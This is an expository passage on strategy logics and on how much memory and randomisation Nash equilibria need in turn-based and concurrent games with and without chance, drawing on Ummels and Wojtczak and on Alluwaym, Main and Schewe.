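SGL restricts only the agents that a quantifier names, while HyperSt² restricts every agent, and this difference matters for security claims. Suppose the agent at the hub is an intruder who must fetch a key at a before opening a door at b. Over memoryless deterministic strategies, the HyperSt² formula for "the intruder always fails" is true, while SGL's P≤0(◇(a ∧ ◇b)) is false.

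When a designer uses HyperSt² to guarantee a goal, the adversary has the opposite goal, which determines whether memory can make the adversary more dangerous. Reachability and safety goals are opposites of each other, and the opposite of a parity goal is another parity goal. For these three kinds of goal, a memoryless adversary is as dangerous as any other once the protecting agents' memoryless strategies are fixed. The opposite of a Rabin goal is a Streett goal, for which a deterministic adversary may need memory. The robot with two rooms has a Streett goal.

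SGL's unrestricted agents also allow a stricter test of optimality. For a given number c, the formula

P≤c(ψ) ∧ ⟨⟨1⟩⟩P≥c(ψ)

means that agent 1 has a strategy in the chosen class that earns c, and that no strategy of any kind earns more. For the hub's goal ψ, no c makes this true over memoryless strategies. It is true for c = 1 if the quantifier ranges over finite-memory strategies.

An equilibrium is harder to treat this way. In SGL's formula for an equilibrium with payoffs c1 and c2, each agent's alternatives have to belong to the restricted class, because SGL has no operator that releases an agent from its strategy without giving it a new one. The order of the quantifiers can help one of the two agents:

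⟨⟨2⟩⟩ ( P≤c1(ψ1) ∧ ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ ( P=c1(ψ1) ∧ P=c2(ψ2) ∧ ‖2‖P≤c2(ψ2) ) ).

When the first condition is evaluated, agent 1 has no strategy yet, so the condition covers everything agent 1 could do against agent 2's strategy. Agent 2's alternatives remain restricted. This version is useful if only agent 1's goal requires memory.

Limiting the memory of the agents who make a guarantee can also leave the guarantee just as strong. Brice and colleagues study concurrent games with chance in which the members of a team randomise separately, and prove that if a team can reach a target with probability greater than t, it can do so with memoryless strategies. In their example, two robots push an object to the left or right of a sliding door while an opponent decides which side is open. The object passes if both robots choose the open side, stays put if both choose the closed side, and breaks if they choose different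 sides. If each robot tosses a fair coin in every round, the probability x of success satisfies x = 1/4 + x/4, so x = 1/3, and no strategy with memory guarantees more.

### Threats that need memory

A limit on memory can also remove equilibria, because an agent that needs no memory to respond to the others may still need it to punish them.

Ummels and Wojtczak give an example of a game without chance. Play passes agents 1 and 2 on its way to an end state where only agent 0 wins. Either of them can divert it to a state where agent 0 decides which of the two wins. If agent 0 remembers who diverted play, it can make the other one win, so neither gains by diverting it. A memoryless agent 0 has to choose the winner in the same way whoever diverted play. If it lets agent 2 win with positive probability, agent 2 gains by diverting play, and otherwise agent 1 does. The game therefore has an equilibrium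 in which agent 0 wins with probability 1, but no memoryless equilibrium, even a randomised one, in which agent 0 wins with positive probability.

Requiring deterministic strategies can have the same effect. Suppose agents 1 and 2 can each leave a game, and both receive 1/2 if either does. If both stay, agent 0 succeeds and picks one of them to receive 1 and the other nothing. If agent 0 picks by tossing a fair coin, agents 1 and 2 each expect 1/2 and neither gains by leaving. If agent 0 picks deterministically, the one who would get nothing prefers to leave. Ummels and Wojtczak use a game of this kind to show that agent 0 may succeed in a memoryless randomised equilibrium but not in any deterministic one.

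A memoryless search that finds no equilibrium in which agent 0 wins may therefore have missed one that depends on memory.

### Where equilibria exist

Ummels and Wojtczak prove that turn-based games with chance have a deterministic finite-memory equilibrium if all goals are ω-regular. Each agent plays a strategy that remains maximin-optimal after every history the strategy can produce. Since the strategies are deterministic, the other agents notice any deviation and together hold the deviator to the value it could have guaranteed itself, so it gains nothing by deviating. The agents need memory to know whom to punish.

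An earlier proof allowed starting from any maximin-optimal strategies. Ummels and Wojtczak refute this with a small game in which agent 0 can win by handing the move to agent 1, who then chooses whether to win as well. At the start, agent 1 cannot guarantee itself anything, because agent 0 might not hand over the move. Losing on purpose is therefore maximin-optimal for agent 1, but no threat can keep it from choosing to win.

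*Simple Nash Equilibria for Qualitative Multiplayer Games* (Alluwaym, Main and Schewe, 2026) surveys which other games have equilibria and whether those equilibria need memory. The table combines this survey and the paper's own theorems with the result of Ummels and Wojtczak. "Discounted rewards" are payoffs that count for less the later they arrive.

| Game | Chance | Goals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
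| turn-based | yes | ω-regular | a deterministic finite-memory equilibrium always exists |
| turn-based | yes | reachability, or safety | some games have no memoryless equilibrium, even with randomisation |
| concurrent | yes | safety | an equilibrium always exists, but not always a memoryless one |
| concurrent | yes | reachability | a memoryless ε-equilibrium exists for every ε > 0 |
| concurrent | yes | discounted rewards | a memoryless randomised subgame-perfect equilibrium always exists |
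| turn-based | no | reachability, safety and simple Muller goals, in any mixture | a memoryless randomised subgame-perfect equilibrium always exists |
| turn-based | no | more complex Muller goals | some games have no memoryless equilibrium |

A concurrent game may have no exact equilibrium if one agent has a reachability goal and another wants to prevent it. In the game with the snowball, agent 2 can get home with a probability as close to 1 as it likes by running with a small enough probability in every round. No strategy guarantees that it gets home, because agent 1 could throw in a round in which agent 2 might run. Agent 1 can therefore always gain a little, and memory does not help agent 2 as it does at the hub. For games in which *every* agent has a reachability goal, Alluwaym and colleagues cite a 1996 paper as showing that exact equilibria need not exist, while Rajasekaran and Vardi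 treat the question as open.

### How much memory is enough without chance

In turn-based games without chance, the number of agents can limit the memory that an equilibrium needs. *Arena-independent Memory Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Reachability Games* (Main, 2023) shows how to turn any equilibrium in deterministic strategies into one where every agent that met its goal before still does. With n agents, each strategy in the new equilibrium needs at most n² modes for reachability goals and n² + 2n for safety goals. Three agents with reachability goals thus need at most nine modes each. These bounds don't depend on the number of states, which can be infinite.

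The strategies in the usual construction store the whole course of play and punish every departure from it. Main observes that some departures need no punishment, so the strategies can store less. For Büchi goals, which require play to visit a target infinitely often, the memory needed has no bound that is independent of the number of states. Main describes a family of two-agent games in which the memory has to grow in proportion to that number.

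These bounds would make a bounded-memory search complete for some questions about games without chance. Suppose the search covers all deterministic profiles with n² modes per agent and tests each one against unrestricted deviations. If it finds no equilibrium in which certain agents reach their targets, then no such equilibrium exists in deterministic strategies. With chance, the eleven-agent game built from a counter needs infinite memory, even though all its goals are reachability goals.

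Alluwaym and colleagues ask when equilibria need no memory. Their agents may randomise, but the game itself involves no chance. A Muller goal is "simple" in the table's sense if, for each acceptable set of infinitely recurring states, either all its supersets or all its subsets are also acceptable. This covers Büchi goals and parity goals with the priorities 0, 1 and 2.

The algorithm begins with a part of the game that play cannot leave and in which every state can be reached from every other. If all agents move at random there, play visits every state of that part. Agents with a reachability target in it succeed, and those without one could not have succeeded. Random play is the worst case for an agent with a safety goal, so if such an agent can stay safe against random play when starting from certain states, it can stay safe from those states against any play. The algorithm fixes that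 agent's moves first and then searches again for a part that play cannot leave. It then works outwards, making agents move to states from which they are known to succeed and drop moves to states from which they are known to fail. The procedure takes polynomial time.

The random moves are necessary if some agents have reachability goals and others have safety goals. In one example, six agents stand in a circle and pass a token to a neighbour. Every second agent wants the token to get beyond its two neighbours, and the other three want it never to get beyond theirs. Suppose the three agents with reachability goals all pass clockwise. The other three then do best to pass the token straight back, so it moves back and forth between two agents. But then one of the agents with a reachability goal could pass anticlockwise instead, and the token would travel on. The remaining deterministic cases fail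 for similar reasons. If all six agents pass at random, the token goes everywhere and no agent can change its result.

For more complex Muller goals, a memoryless equilibrium may not exist even when agents can randomise. In another example, two agents take turns forever, each choosing between two states. If both eventually settle on one choice, agent 1 wins if the choices match and agent 2 wins if they differ. If only one agent settles, that agent wins, and if neither does, both lose. No memoryless profile is an equilibrium. If both agents play deterministically, one of them loses and would win by switching its choice. If an agent randomises, it would do better by settling on a suitable choice.

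This game has an equilibrium when each agent's strategy has two modes. Agent 1 always copies agent 2's last choice, and agent 2 always picks the opposite of agent 1's last choice. Neither ever settles on one choice, so both lose. If one agent did settle, the other would settle on the winning reply, so neither can gain by deviating. The formula "an equilibrium exists" is therefore false over memoryless strategies and true over strategies with two modes.

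Deterministic memoryless strategies are enough for mixtures of reachability and safety goals if play can never leave a target or unsafe state after reaching it. Alluwaym and colleagues leave open whether such strategies are enough in games where all agents have reachability goals, or all have safety goals, without this condition.
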